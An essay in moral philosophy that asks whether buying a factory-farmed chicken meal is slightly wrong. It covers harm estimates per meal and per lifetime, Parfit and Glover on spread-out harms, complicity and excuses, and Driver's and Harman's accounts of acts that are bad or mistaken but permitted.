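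Suppose farmers produce an extra 0.7 pounds of beef for each extra pound people buy, which is within the range economists have estimated for meat. For a half-pound of beef to cause as much pain as the chicken meal, each cow would have to spend about thirteen months of its roughly fourteen-month life in disabling pain, day and night. Even if a cow's pain mattered ten times as much as a chicken's, the two meals would be equally bad only if each cow spent nearly six weeks in such pain. According to Budolfson, most cattle raised for beef live in good conditions until they reach the feedlot.

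This is awkward for people who give up red meat on moral grounds and eat more chicken. The average American will have about 60 pounds of beef available in 2026. Replacing it all with chicken would spare one cow every fifteen years but kill about twelve more chickens every year. Beef does more damage to the climate, which could count against it, but someone who cares mainly about the animals' pain should probably switch from chicken to beef.

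So "eating meat is slightly wrong" may be true of the beef and false of the chicken. If Budolfson is right about ranchers, it could also be false of the beef, but for a different reason, since the purchase would cause hardly any harm.

### One meal, a year and a lifetime

Norcross's figure of 25 birds is for one person's eating over a year, whereas the 3.7 hours are for one lunch. The table below uses the average American consumption of chicken and the same assumptions about pain. The last column shows the result after subtracting the pleasure and giving the bird's pain a weight of 1/30, which makes a single meal slightly wrong.

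| | Birds bought | Extra birds raised | Disabling pain | Harm minus pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meal | 0.1 | 0.08 | 3.7 hours | 2 minutes |
| One year | 21 | 16 | 33 days | 9 hours |
| Sixty years | 1,270 | 960 | 5.4 years | 3 weeks |

On these numbers, a woman who eats chicken all her life does something slightly wrong each time, but the total harm is equivalent to putting a stranger through about nine weeks of disabling pain. That harm outweighs all her extra pleasure by the equivalent of three weeks of such pain. Each act can be slightly wrong even when the total harm is large, just as a man who steals a chocolate bar from the same shop every day for sixty years commits a petty theft each time but steals more than 20,000 bars.

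Assessing a diet over a longer period makes the wrong larger, but it can't make a permissible diet wrong if the meals are independent and all alike, because the pleasure grows as fast as the harm. If a bird's pain counted for so little that one lunch was permissible, sixty years of such lunches would be permissible too.

The period we choose affects what we should compare eating chicken with. It would be unfair to compare a lifetime of eating meat with one broken promise, or one lunch with all the puppies Fred has ever butchered. Fred butchers a puppy every week, while the average American eats a chicken about every seventeen days. Over a year the two are closer than most people would like, although a puppy in Fred's basement suffers for six months and a chicken lives for about forty days. One chicken meal is much less serious than anything Fred does to a puppy.

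The right period for measuring harm depends on the decision. A woman at a lunch counter is deciding about one meal, so it would be strange to tell her that she is about to do nine weeks' worth of harm. If she is deciding whether to become a vegetarian, the harm of one meal is far too small a figure. Someone who only ever considers the next meal may never notice the larger wrong.

We could also ask about a single bite instead of a meal. We can make any wrong look slight by dividing the act finely enough. A man who poisons his wife with a thousand harmless-looking doses can't excuse himself by pointing out how little each dose did.

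### Tiny harms to many victims

The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar trick in 1975, with many victims. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say he did no noticeable harm to anyone.

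Derek Parfit's version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. Each turn increases the pain imperceptibly, until it is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers the same severe pain as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

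Glover and Parfit thought it absurd that spreading out the harm should excuse anybody. The bandit still takes a hundred beans from the village. If we measure his wrong by the total loss he causes rather than the largest loss to any one person, it is as serious in the second week as in the first. But if a hundred bandits each took one bean from the same bowl and then went home, each would do only a slight wrong, even though together they would take the villager's whole lunch.

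Whether slight wrongs add up to a serious one depends on who commits them. One person's many small thefts add up to a serious wrong on her part, but slight wrongs by different people can add up to a disaster without making any of them a great wrongdoer. The total of 88 billion animals comes from many people's wrongs in this way. A person who buys a chicken meal has done her own share, and other people's shares don't make her wrong any greater.

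Her case also differs from the bandits' in the likelihood and size of the harm. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post on Chappell's blog, quotes Julia Nefsky's distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a tiny difference. Each bandit is certain to make a tiny difference to every victim. The chicken buyer will probably make no difference, but if she does, birds will suffer for weeks. She therefore can't appeal to the view that tiny harms to separate victims never add up, because the harm she risks isn't tiny for any victim.

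Parfit also suggested that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. A buyer who expects to add two-thirds of a bird for each one she buys doesn't need this principle to see what is wrong with her purchase. The principle would matter if Budolfson were right, because it might then imply that she was wrong to join in something terrible that would have happened without her.

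## Participation, ignorance, effort and blame

A buyer who accepts that her purchase harms birds may still call it only slightly wrong. She has never hurt a chicken herself. Everyone she knows eats chicken, she doesn't think about farms when she reads a menu, and the last time she gave up meat she lasted a month. These are reasons to think better of her, but it is less clear that they make the purchase less wrong.

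A person can deserve little blame for a gravely wrong act and a lot of blame for a slightly wrong one. Suppose someone drugs a man's drink, and the man loses most of his self-control and beats a stranger half to death. The beating is gravely wrong, but he deserves little blame for it. Now suppose a man smashes his neighbour's mug because he thinks it was her late husband's last present to her. She actually bought it at a supermarket last week. Breaking a cheap mug is only slightly wrong, but he deserves a lot of blame for it.

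Hurka allows for this in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, where blame depends on how serious the wrong is, the agent's motive, whether she acted under duress, and whether her ignorance was her own fault. He thinks guilt is a response to the act, while shame can be a response to the motive, so the man who broke the mug should feel a little guilt and a great deal of shame.

Abbate (2020), in *Meat Eating and Moral Responsibility*, uses the related distinction between a justification and an excuse. If you kill an attacker in self-defence, you have a justification, so you did nothing wrong. If you kill someone because you were out of your mind on a drug you never agreed to take, you have an excuse. The killing was still wrong, but you aren't fully responsible for it. If the buyer's reasons are only excuses, the purchase is just as wrong as it would be without them.

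### Paying someone else to do it

The buyer may say that the farmer does the harm. Norcross's Fred, who torments puppies to restore his taste for chocolate, could say something similar if he were too squeamish to do it himself and hired someone else. Norcross thinks we would judge him no better for it. The buyer is less closely involved, because she doesn't order anyone to hurt a particular bird and the farmer has many other customers. But if her purchase adds to the number of birds, the farmer's involvement doesn't reduce their pain.

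The farmer's role matters more if Budolfson is right and her purchase has almost no effect on production. We then need another reason to think it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four accounts of why it might be wrong to consume something that other people produced wrongly, and tests them on these cases:

- Alma runs a restaurant whose chef she keeps in shackles. She would run it however few people came, and she burns the takings. You eat there.
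- You pay your rent, knowing that your landlord will spend it on wrongfully produced meat.
- Bob and Cece meet in a support group after a terrorist bomb injures them both. They fall in love and end up happier than they were before the attack.

Most people will think it wrong to eat at Alma's restaurant, but not wrong to pay the rent or to marry someone you met because of a bomb.

| Why consuming is wrong | Eating at Alma's | Paying the rent | Bob and Cece's happiness |
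|---|---|---|---|
| It causes more wrongdoing | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| It benefits from wrongdoing | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| It takes part in wrongdoing | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| It shows a bad attitude to wrongdoing | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The last two accounts give the expected verdicts, but neither is very precise. Jain monks try to avoid all violence, and boiling water kills the tiny organisms in it, so they let lay followers boil their water for them. It is hard to say whether the monks take part in the killing. It is unclear what attitude a person shows by eating meat in secret, or why buying meat should show support for the industry when paying the landlord doesn't. The philosopher Julia Driver combines the two accounts. She thinks meat-eaters are complicit because they take part, and that their participation is objectionable because eating the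 meat "displays a willingness to cooperate" with the people who produced it.

None of this settles how serious complicity is. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) argues that complicity is enough to make buying meat wrong even if the purchase adds no suffering, but only when the buyer has reasonable alternatives. Alice, for example, may deal with a racist estate agent if she would otherwise become homeless. Her case shows that a desperate need can override the duty to stay out of other people's wrongdoing, but not that a preference for chicken over chickpeas nearly outweighs that duty.

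A leftover sandwich is a better test of how much complicity matters by itself. Bobier and Milburn (2025), in *Eating food produced in harmful ways*, imagine a turkey sandwich that will go to landfill unless you eat it. Some people object that eating it endorses the industry after the fact. If they are right, eating it seems a good candidate for a slight wrong, because you haven't paid anyone and no farmer will raise another turkey as a result. Anyone who thinks buying a chicken meal is much worse than eating the sandwich must think that most of what is wrong with buying the meal has to do with its effects.

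*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* makes the related objection that appeals to complicity give too little weight to reducing animals' suffering. Suppose a woman could either refuse chicken at one dinner or eat it politely and persuade her host, who runs a school canteen, to stop serving it. If all that mattered were avoiding complicity, she should refuse, however many birds she could have spared by persuading her host.

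Complicity can explain why a purchase with no effects is still slightly wrong, but it can't make a harmful purchase less wrong. A person who harms a bird and also takes part in a cruel industry has done at least as much wrong as one who only harms the bird.

### Ignorance and custom

A University of Colorado course handout gives an extreme case of innocent ignorance, in which you drum your fingers on a table and later learn that this set off an earthquake that killed people. We could hardly blame you, because nobody could have foreseen it. Some people who buy chicken may know just as little about farms. Norcross limits his comparison with Fred to those who know at least partly how the animals live, and he adds that anyone who has read his article can no longer claim ignorance.

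The buyer in the standard case knows that the birds suffer. Abbate thinks such buyers still have a partial excuse because, unlike Fred, they are following the customs of their society. On this view, they don't deserve the same condemnation as Fred, even if buying factory-farmed meat is as wrong as what he does.

Part of the excuse is what Abbate calls social duress. Suppose George threatens to steal Jane's bike, which her late grandfather gave her, unless she steals Bob's. Jane isn't in physical danger, but stealing Bob's bike is more excusable than if she did it out of dislike for him. Similarly, someone who gives up meat may risk quarrelling with her family or losing her friends, and a man may risk looking unmanly. Abbate cites research in which about 84% of people who tried a vegetarian diet eventually went back to meat, and notes that many former vegetarians say they did so because the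 diet hurt their social lives.

This is a reasonable excuse for a teenager whose parents serve roast chicken every Sunday. But Abbate requires that the person act wrongly *because* of the pressure and have no reasonably easy alternative. A woman eating alone at a café that serves a good chickpea curry seems to meet neither condition. She could say that her upbringing gave her the taste for chicken, but upbringing shapes most tastes, and we don't usually call that duress.

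Custom can also hide the wrongness of an act from people who know all the facts. A person may know that chickens live in pain and not see that this matters morally. Abbate draws on the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who argues that people are usually not negligent when they accept the moral assumptions on which their whole society runs, because questioning them takes unusual reflection. Abbate therefore excuses ordinary consumers but holds philosophers, who are trained to question such assumptions, fully responsible. On this view, a philosopher and a plumber who buy the same chicken meal do the same wrong, but only the philosopher is fully to blame.

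Custom can lessen blame without making the act less wrong. A man who grew up where everyone took slavery for granted may deserve less blame for owning slaves than a man who enslaved someone today, but few people would conclude that he did only a slight wrong. Someone who calls the chicken meal slightly wrong cannot plead complete moral ignorance, because she already sees something wrong with it. At most she can say that custom keeps her from seeing how wrong it is, but then custom has distorted her judgment that it is only slightly wrong.

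Abbate's remaining excuse is habit. Someone who has ordered chicken in the same cafeteria for years may do so without thinking about birds, and some philosophers hold that we are to blame only for what we consciously recognise as wrong at the time. That view seems to excuse too much, since we blame a driver who looks at his phone out of habit partly because he isn't thinking about pedestrians.

Abbate reserves the word "blameworthy" for people who are fully responsible, and so concludes that ordinary meat-eaters aren't blameworthy but should feel regret, remorse and shame. Others would say that they deserve some blame. The two views differ mostly in wording, since on both, meat-eaters have done something wrong and should be sorry.

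*a meaty problem* discusses "conflicted carnivores", who admit that they can't justify eating meat but eat it with little or no guilt. Weakness of will is a poor explanation, because these people act on their principles in other parts of their lives. The proposed explanation is that moral motivation needs feelings as well as rules, and that the feelings of the society around them don't support their beliefs about meat. Low guilt is poor evidence that the wrong is small, because guilt can fall while the act stays the same. Reynolds (2021), reporting on a psychological study in *Expressing outrage at factory farming makes people feel less guilty*, describes how blaming third parties can relieve the discomfort that meat-eaters feel.

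### How hard it is to do better

Kant wrote in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that how far we can impute an action to someone, that is, credit or blame her for it, depends on "the magnitude of the obstacles that had to be overcome". Some obstacles are natural, such as fear or exhaustion, and others are moral, such as a duty against the act. A man who rescues a stranger at great sacrifice to himself deserves more credit because the natural obstacles were large. Someone who does wrong deserves more blame if little stood in the way of doing right and she broke a strong duty. It also matters whether she acted while agitated or after cool deliberation.

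Saunders (2018), in *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, illustrates degrees of responsibility with two people who each steal a chicken. Both commit the same wrong, but if someone drugged one of them beforehand, that thief is less responsible, in proportion to the loss of control. Saunders doubts that Kant was entitled to say this. Kant held that we can regard any action either as an event in nature, fully determined by earlier causes, or as the choice of a free agent outside the natural order, who could always have done otherwise. Neither view seems to allow for an agent who was partly free.

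Blöser (2015), in *Degrees of Responsibility in Kant's Practical Philosophy*, replies that Kant used two senses of responsibility. Being an accountable person is all or nothing, but the praise or blame deserved for a particular act can come in degrees. Saunders rejects this reply. Whichever of them is right, Kant's remark matches what most people think about the two thieves, and a theory that couldn't accommodate it would be worse for that.

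In the standard case, the curry is on the menu, the buyer can afford it, and nobody is hurrying her. If she has a strong duty not to pay for the chicken, then Kant's remark implies that she deserves nearly the most blame possible for breaking it. A man whose depression has left him able to face only four or five familiar meals, one of them chicken, deserves much less blame for buying it.

A buyer who tried to give up meat and lasted a month found it hard to give up meat for good. Turning down one chicken meal is easier, just as refusing a cigarette is easier than giving up smoking, so difficulty is a better excuse for failing to stay off meat than for buying a particular meal. To claim that the difficulty makes her purchase less wrong, and not only more forgivable, she would also have to follow Eriksson, who includes easiness in the formula for wrongness itself.

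### When wrongness depends on blame

Some philosophers think we can't separate wrongness from blame so neatly. Mason cites Mill, who thought that when we call an act wrong, we imply that whoever does it should face some punishment, whether from the law, from other people's opinion or only from their own conscience. On this view, eating the chicken meal is slightly wrong if it deserves only a twinge of conscience, and not wrong if it deserves no punishment at all.

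Norcross objects that punishing someone who has done nothing wrong can have good results, as when a government makes an example of a scapegoat. Mason agrees, but thinks Norcross misreads Mill, whose point is that wrong acts make punishment *fitting*, whether or not it would be useful. She adds that we call an act wrong only if it is connected to the agent's intentions in the right way, and that this link would be lost if wrongness depended on results alone.

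Abbate notes that some consequentialists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. If the right act is the one with the best expected results, given what the agent could be expected to know, then an excusable mistake can make an act less wrong, or not wrong at all. On this view, the person who drummed on the table and set off the earthquake did nothing wrong.

That seems the right verdict on the drumming. But the simple form of Mill's view also implies that the drugged man who beat a stranger did hardly anything wrong, which is much harder to believe. Later writers in the sentimentalist tradition, which explains moral judgements through feelings such as guilt and resentment, have avoided the problem by setting excuses aside. Allan Gibbard holds that an act is wrong if someone would be to blame for doing it in a normal frame of mind because she didn't care enough about the standards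 it violates. Stephen Darwall similarly connects wrongness with the blame someone would deserve if she had no excuse. On these views, the drugged man's act is gravely wrong, because a sober man who did the same thing would deserve severe blame.

This also lets us test whether "slightly wrong" describes the buyer or her purchase. We can take away every excuse and see how much blame is left. Imagine a philosopher who has visited the farm, believes that the birds' pain matters, dines alone, and could easily order the curry. She thinks about all this for a minute and orders the chicken. Someone who would still blame her only mildly really thinks the purchase is a small wrong. Someone who finds her appalling thinks it is a serious wrong and was being lenient towards ordinary buyers.

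People will disagree about her because they disagree about how much a bird's pain counts and how much of it she causes. But they can use the test to work out what they meant. It also shows why it is risky to judge how wrong an act is by how we treat our friends who do it, since nearly all of them have some excuse.

### The cheeseburger ethicist

Eric Schwitzgebel uses the phrase "cheeseburger ethicist" for a moral philosopher who believes that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway. Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian, accepts the description. He thinks the interests of farmed animals clearly outweigh our interest in eating them, so most purchases of meat are unjustified. But he also thinks an unjustified act need not be a big deal. Staying up too late playing computer games is a mistake, for example, but it would also be a mistake to devote great effort to never doing it again.

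Chappell applies the same reasoning to meat. People have limited energy for improving their conduct and should use it where it does the most good, which for most people means giving more to effective charities. Chappell has given over $10,000 to help farmed animals and considers this vastly more important than avoiding meat. Chappell would rather persuade ten people to donate to effective animal charities than persuade them to become vegan. Chappell does not mean to excuse the industry, and calls it an abomination.

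The argument is sound as advice, but it applies to fewer people than it may seem to. It assumes that the effort of avoiding meat would otherwise go to something better, which isn't true of a woman who orders the chicken and gives nothing to charity. It also requires that effort to be substantial. Chappell agrees that people who could easily become vegan should do so, and the buyer in the standard case could easily have the curry at least this once.

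A wrong can also be a low priority without being small. After a train crash, a doctor may rightly leave a man with a badly broken leg to treat passengers who are bleeding to death, but his injury is still serious. Eating meat could be far down a utilitarian's list of things to change because it does little harm, or because changing the things above it would do an enormous amount of good.

Critics have also objected to the choice of food. They accept that an occasional cheeseburger may not matter much, but think buying a factory-farmed chicken is quite a big deal. This fits the earlier comparison of beef with chicken, and Chappell seems to agree, since cutting down on chicken and turkey is among the first changes Chappell recommends. So the relaxed verdict on cheeseburgers can't simply be applied to the standard case.

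Chappell denies that eating meat is like torturing puppies. Critics make the more basic objection that it is at least like paying torturers for a video because you enjoy watching it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the buyer enjoys the suffering, whereas the diner would prefer that the bird had not suffered. So the critics offer another, in which you buy a piglet, keep it in a dark cage for six months and slaughter it. They ask why, if this is nearly as bad as torturing a puppy, paying somebody else to do it should not trouble your conscience.

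A defender of Chappell can answer that the difference between paying for factory farming and torturing an animal yourself is psychological. Both may be very hard to justify, just as it may be very hard to justify either keeping money that would save a child abroad or watching a child drown in front of you. But it takes a much more callous person to watch the child drown, and so that person deserves more guilt and blame. Norcross would reject this answer, because he thinks that our greater sympathy for puppies than for farm animals is a merely psychological difference with no serious moral significance. He is right that it can't show that a chicken matters less than a puppy. But the defender only needs the claim that we can learn something about a person from the fact that she overcomes her sympathy, and that claim can still be true.

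However, if buying the chicken is very hard to justify and only the guilt it calls for is small, then on this defence Chappell is claiming that the buyer is only slightly to blame, not that the purchase is slightly wrong.

### Whether it can be reasonable to do wrong

Someone who accepts that her purchase is slightly wrong may still ask why she shouldn't make it. Chappell answers that she has decisive reason not to, because the purchase is a practical mistake as well as a moral one, though not one worth much effort to avoid. Parfit thought that self-interest can give us sufficient reason to act wrongly, so he would allow that she might not be making a practical mistake.

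Suppose, for example, that a bird's pain counts for a thirtieth as much as a person's. On the earlier numbers, one chicken meal then does harm equivalent to about seven and a half minutes of a person's pain, and gives the buyer pleasure worth five minutes. If it is reasonable for her to care about her own pleasure 1.5 times as much as an equal amount of someone else's pain, she has sufficient reason to buy the meal. If the bird's pain counts for a tenth as much, the harm comes to about 22 minutes, and it would have to be reasonable for her to care about her own pleasure more than four times as much. So self-interest could make it reasonable to commit a slight wrong but not a serious one, which is roughly what many people believe.

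Darwall gives a reason to think that moral reasons always override other reasons. When we blame someone, we imply that she should have acted differently, and it makes little sense to add that she had good enough reason to do what she did. If a wrong act is one that deserves blame in the absence of an excuse, then nobody can have sufficient reason to do it. Mason compares moral demands with legal ones, since both come with some form of enforcement. But guilt differs from a fine, so the comparison doesn't seem to offer a way around Darwall's conclusion. A driver can reasonably decide to park illegally and pay the fine, but a person who feels guilty wishes that she had acted differently, and she can hardly plan on wishing this while believing that she is choosing well.

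Ordinary life offers some evidence on the other side. Suppose a man has promised to go to his niece's school concert but instead goes to watch his team in its first cup final for fifty years. He apologises sincerely to her and admits to a friend that he would do it again. Darwall could say that the promise was outweighed, so the man did nothing wrong and owes his niece only an explanation. But the man may feel that he owes her more than that, and that he really did let her down for a football match, and it would be strange to insist that he must be confused.

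Cases of this kind are rare because morality already takes account of what we want. If the man's reason for going had been much stronger, such as a last chance to see his dying brother, nobody would think he had wronged his niece. Likewise, if morality allows the buyer to give her own pleasure one and a half times its normal weight, then the meal that does seven and a half minutes' worth of harm is permissible, even if it is shabby. She can sensibly do something she knows is slightly wrong only if morality forbids that extra weight and reason allows it.

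## Acts that are bad but permitted

Someone who calls the chicken meal "slightly bad" may not think it wrong at all. They may think the buyer ought to have had the curry, and think a little less of the buyer for choosing the chicken, without believing that morality forbids it. On this reading, the buyer is more like someone who never buys a round of drinks than someone who leaves without paying for their own.

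### Driver's train seat

In 1992 Julia Driver gave the name "suberogatory" to acts that are bad to do but not forbidden. The word mirrors "supererogatory", which describes acts that are good to do but go beyond duty. Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, retell two of her cases. You board a train and want the window seat, but if you take it, a happy couple won't be able to sit together. Giving it up would be more than you have to do. Taking it is within your rights, yet it seems worse than neutral. In the other case, a friend who once helped you move flat now needs help with her own move, and you have nothing else to do. It seems too strong to say that you must help, since you never agreed to return the favour, but refusing still seems bad. (Ross, who thought the duty to return services very strict, would have called the refusal wrong.)

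The philosopher David Heyd thinks that acts that are bad but permitted are only ever somewhat bad, while Driver thinks that some of them are worse than some wrong acts. Suppose, for example, that a man is permitted to refuse his dying brother a kidney. Refusing would still be much worse than stealing a colleague's biscuit, even though the theft is wrong. So a person who calls the chicken meal "slightly bad" in this sense is claiming both that the meal is permitted and that there isn't much against it, and either claim could be true without the other.

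### Whether the category is stable

Hallie Liberto argued in 2012 that we don't need a category of bad but permitted acts, because each act in Driver's cases is either neutral or wrong once the case is fully described. If the couple on the train announce that these are their last hours together before one of them goes to war, it is wrong to take the seat. If they are commuters who will see each other at supper, there is presumably nothing wrong with taking it.

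Liberto thinks Driver overlooks some wrongs by assuming that a wrong act always violates somebody's rights. On Liberto's view, a man who lets a toddler drown to save his expensive suit acts wrongly but violates nobody's rights, and so does one who insults a fat child for no good reason. She calls these acts "mere wrongs". Other people have a moral reason to prevent a violation of rights, such as hitting the child. They needn't have any reason to prevent a mere wrong, and they have a reason not to interfere.

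Atkins and Nance find it hard to believe that morality forbids letting the toddler drown if there need be no reason to stop it. They also argue that the same reasoning would leave no supererogatory acts, because we could say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade fulfils a "mere duty", one that nobody has a reason to make him fulfil. Few philosophers would accept this.

Their objection works against Liberto's definition of a mere wrong, but not against the simpler suspicion that taking the window seat is a very small wrong. Couples range from two people who barely mind where they sit to the pair about to part for the war. Driver can say that for some couples in the middle, taking the seat is bad but permitted. Liberto has to say that taking it goes straight from neutral to wrong as the couples mind more, which sounds abrupt, but she can add that the first wrongs are tiny. The two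 could agree exactly how disappointed each couple would be and still disagree about whether morality forbids taking the seat.

A 2025 paper by Culak, summarised on the PhilPeople page *Christian Culak*, offers a newer defence of the category based on character. It describes people who are disposed to get away with acts that push the boundaries of what is permissible without crossing them. Someone who takes the window seat on every journey might have a flaw of this kind, even if she was within her rights each time, and so might a woman who always orders the chicken.

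### Harman's argument

In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Elizabeth Harman (2016) defines a moral mistake as an act that a person should not do, all things considered, because of moral reasons. "All things considered" means counting everything that bears on the choice, including the person's own interests. By "moral reasons" she means reasons concerned with others. Most philosophers assume that every moral mistake is wrong, but she argues that some are permissible.

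Her main example is Amanda, a philosophy professor whose two-year-old will wake her early. At eleven at night a student called Joe emails her the third draft of a paper that is due at noon the next day. She has already commented on two drafts. Joe is struggling but close to a breakthrough, and if he fails the class he will lose his scholarship and have to leave. Commenting would take half an hour. Amanda knows that she has no obligation to do it, but she goes on thinking about it and concludes that she should. Harman claims only that this could be a true story. She also gives a general argument:

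1. Sometimes a supererogatory act is what a person ought to do, all things considered.
2. In some of these cases, all the reasons for doing it are moral reasons.
3. So a person who doesn't do it can make a moral mistake without doing anything wrong.

Someone could reject the first step by saying that once we have done our duty, our reasons never settle whether we should do more. Harman replies that our reasons sometimes settle that we should not do more. For example, Betsy suffers from severe migraines and feels a headache coming on when the six-year-old next door asks to sing her a song. It would be generous to listen, but she should lie down. If reasons can settle that a person should not do something generous, it would be odd if they could never settle that she should.

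But an opponent can accept Betsy's case, in which her own interests clearly outweigh the boy's, and still reject Amanda's. Amanda has no duty to write the comments because she would lose sleep. If her sleep matters enough to release her from a duty, perhaps it also makes going to bed reasonable. If it doesn't matter that much, perhaps she has a duty after all.

To resist this, Harman needs morality to let people favour themselves more than their reasons support. The buyer's extra pleasure from the chicken was worth five minutes of pain. Suppose morality lets her give her own pleasure up to three times the weight of other people's, but it is reasonable for her to give it only one and a half times the weight. Morality then allows her to cause harm equivalent to 15 minutes of a person's pain for the meal, but it is a mistake to cause more than seven and a half minutes' worth. The last column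 of the table swaps the two limits.

| Harm to the bird, in minutes of a person's pain | Morality allows 3 times, reason 1.5 | Morality allows 1.5 times, reason 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.5 | Permissible and reasonable | Permissible and reasonable |
| 7.5 to 15 | Permissible but a mistake | Wrong but reasonable |
| Over 15 | Wrong and a mistake | Wrong and a mistake |

Parfit, who thought that we can have sufficient reason to act wrongly, could accept the last column. Harman can't, because she thinks that if an act is wrong, we should never do it, all things considered. If one meal causes 3.7 hours of pain, as estimated earlier, her middle row applies when a bird's pain counts between about a thirtieth and a fifteenth as much as a person's. Those weights fall within the range that made the meal *slightly wrong* when we subtracted the pleasure from the harm. People could therefore agree about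 how much harm the meal does and how much birds count, and still disagree about whether the meal is slightly wrong or a permissible mistake.

### What is left of the permission

Harman explains how Amanda can be permitted not to write the comments even if moral reasons settle that she should. The explanation distinguishes two kinds of requirement, what morality requires of us and what we ought to do in light of all our reasons. The difference affects how other people may respond. If Amanda goes to bed, she hasn't done what she should have done, and she has failed to respond properly to a moral reason. But she isn't to blame, and Joe can't appropriately resent her, even if he sees that she should have helped him.

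She thinks the suberogatory is different. A person who knowingly does something bad but permitted is typically to blame for it, and the victim can resent being treated badly, though not being treated wrongfully. Driver likewise argues, in a lecture announced in the University of Bergen's *Blame and the Suberogatory*, that people can deserve blame for insisting on their rights when the balance of moral reasons is against it.

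Harman (2015), in *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible*, considers an opponent who would call such acts slightly wrong rather than permitted. In one example, Hannah owns a small garage, and Irene, who is escaping domestic abuse with her three children, brings in her car. Irene can afford the repair only by giving up a night in a motel and driving longer days. Hannah concludes that she shouldn't charge her. Julie, another mechanic, has a customer in a similar position who needs the money for her daughter's asthma medicine. Julie can easily forgo the payment, and it may well be wrong for her to charge. The opponent says that it is also wrong for Hannah to charge, but less wrong than it is for Julie.

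Harman replies that charging Irene couldn't be wrong, because Irene would lose only a night in a motel and some easier driving. Harman adds that Hannah can know that a free repair would go beyond her duty and still sensibly wonder whether she should offer it. On the opponent's view, Hannah couldn't wonder about this without also wondering whether she had a duty. The second reply is better because we often do think as Hannah does, such as when we tell a friend, "You don't have to, but you should."

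The idea of a bad but permitted act is harder to apply to buying chicken. Hannah would only be declining to give something away, while the buyer pays for something that hurts birds. A critic could say that reasons against harming others, unlike reasons to help, always forbid an act if they are strong enough to settle what someone should do. Harman rejects this kind of limit with the case of Cara, who has promised to meet Sam, a nervous flier, at the airport. Her car breaks down, and fixing it in time will cost an extra $100. Sam would understand if she didn't come, and she is free not to, but she may still be right to conclude that she should go because she promised.

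But Cara is free not to go only because keeping her promise has become unexpectedly burdensome. Amanda would lose sleep, and Hannah would go unpaid for a repair. The buyer in the standard case would only have to eat a chickpea curry instead of a chicken curry, so anyone who thinks she is permitted to have the chicken needs another explanation.

Some theories leave no room for such permissions. Fritts and Miller (2020) argue against supererogation in *Must we be perfect*, and the argument from Amanda fails without supererogatory acts. It also fails if morality only ranks acts as better or worse, as the scalar view holds. Harman hopes that people who reject her conclusion will at least agree that holding it is coherent.

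### Vegetarians who say nothing

Harman uses the category of permissible moral mistakes to explain how many vegetarians behave. They strictly avoid meat for moral reasons, yet they go to restaurants that serve it and eat with friends who order it, without criticising them. This would be strange if they thought their friends were acting wrongly, because it generally isn't fine to do nothing at all about other people's wrongdoing. Their behaviour makes sense if they believe, perhaps without having put it into words, that eating meat is a moral mistake but a permissible one. If this belief is true, eating meat isn't wrong, but it is a more serious failing than people suggest when they say only that it would be better to abstain.

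In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewer of *Philosophy Comes to Dinner* wonders whether Harman, in her chapter on meat, thinks most moral vegetarians are mistaken about their own beliefs, since they say that eating meat is wrong. Harman offers a possible explanation of why vegetarians keep quiet when others eat meat, but she doesn't insist that it is the best one. A vegetarian may also keep quiet because she expects criticism to put her friends off, or because she ate chicken herself until last year. Tyler Doggett, in a paper that PhilArchive lists as citing "Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes", argues that it is sometimes permissible to let others do wrong.

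People also let small wrongs pass without comment. If a friend mentions at dinner that she rang in sick to go to the beach, most of us wouldn't object, even if we think she was wrong to lie. So a vegetarian's silence when others eat meat suggests that she doesn't think it gravely wrong, or at least that she can't face saying it is, but it doesn't show that she thinks it permissible.

### Asking what others may demand

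A better way to find out what a person means by "slightly bad" is to ask her what response would fit the act. We can compare a man who misses a lunch date because he couldn't be bothered to go with someone who takes the window seat, and with Amanda, if she goes to bed.

| | May others insist that the person act differently? | Does the person owe an apology or amends? | Is guilt fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
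| Missing the lunch date | Yes | Yes | Yes, a little |
| Taking the window seat | No, they may only ask | No | Disputed |
| Going to bed without helping Joe | No, they may only ask | No | No, at most regret |

Guilt is the least useful of these. If Driver is right that we can deserve blame for a permitted act, a passenger who took the seat may feel guilty for being selfish without thinking he broke a duty. Julius Schönherr argues that we need a separate account of how to criticise minor moral mistakes without blame, and proposes disappointment as an example.

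It works better to ask whether others could insist on the act. The couple can ask for the seat and think badly of you if you refuse, but they can't tell you that you have to move. The friend left waiting at the restaurant could have told the man on the phone that he had to come. Critics may say that this doesn't help, because saying that others may insist on an act just means that it is a duty. That is partly true, but many people have clearer opinions about what they could insist on than about the word "wrong".

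We need to set aside reasons for keeping quiet that have nothing to do with the act. Insisting that someone not eat chicken may be rude at a birthday dinner, or hypocritical if you eat chicken yourself. We also have to let others object on the bird's behalf, since it can't complain or accept an apology. A passer-by can likewise tell a man to stop kicking his dog.

Suppose the buyer in the standard case is having lunch alone with a friend who doesn't eat meat, and asks for her honest opinion about ordering the chicken. If the friend thinks the purchase is slightly wrong, she could say mildly, "You really mustn't." If the buyer orders it anyway, the friend should think that the buyer ought to feel a little guilty and perhaps make amends, for example by donating to a charity that helps farmed birds. If the friend thinks the purchase is bad but permitted, she could say, "I think you should have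 the curry, but it's up to you." She might be disappointed if the buyer chose the chicken, but she wouldn't think the buyer had anything to make up for. *Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist* holds that buying meat is unjustified but no big deal, but this view leaves open which of these the friend should say.

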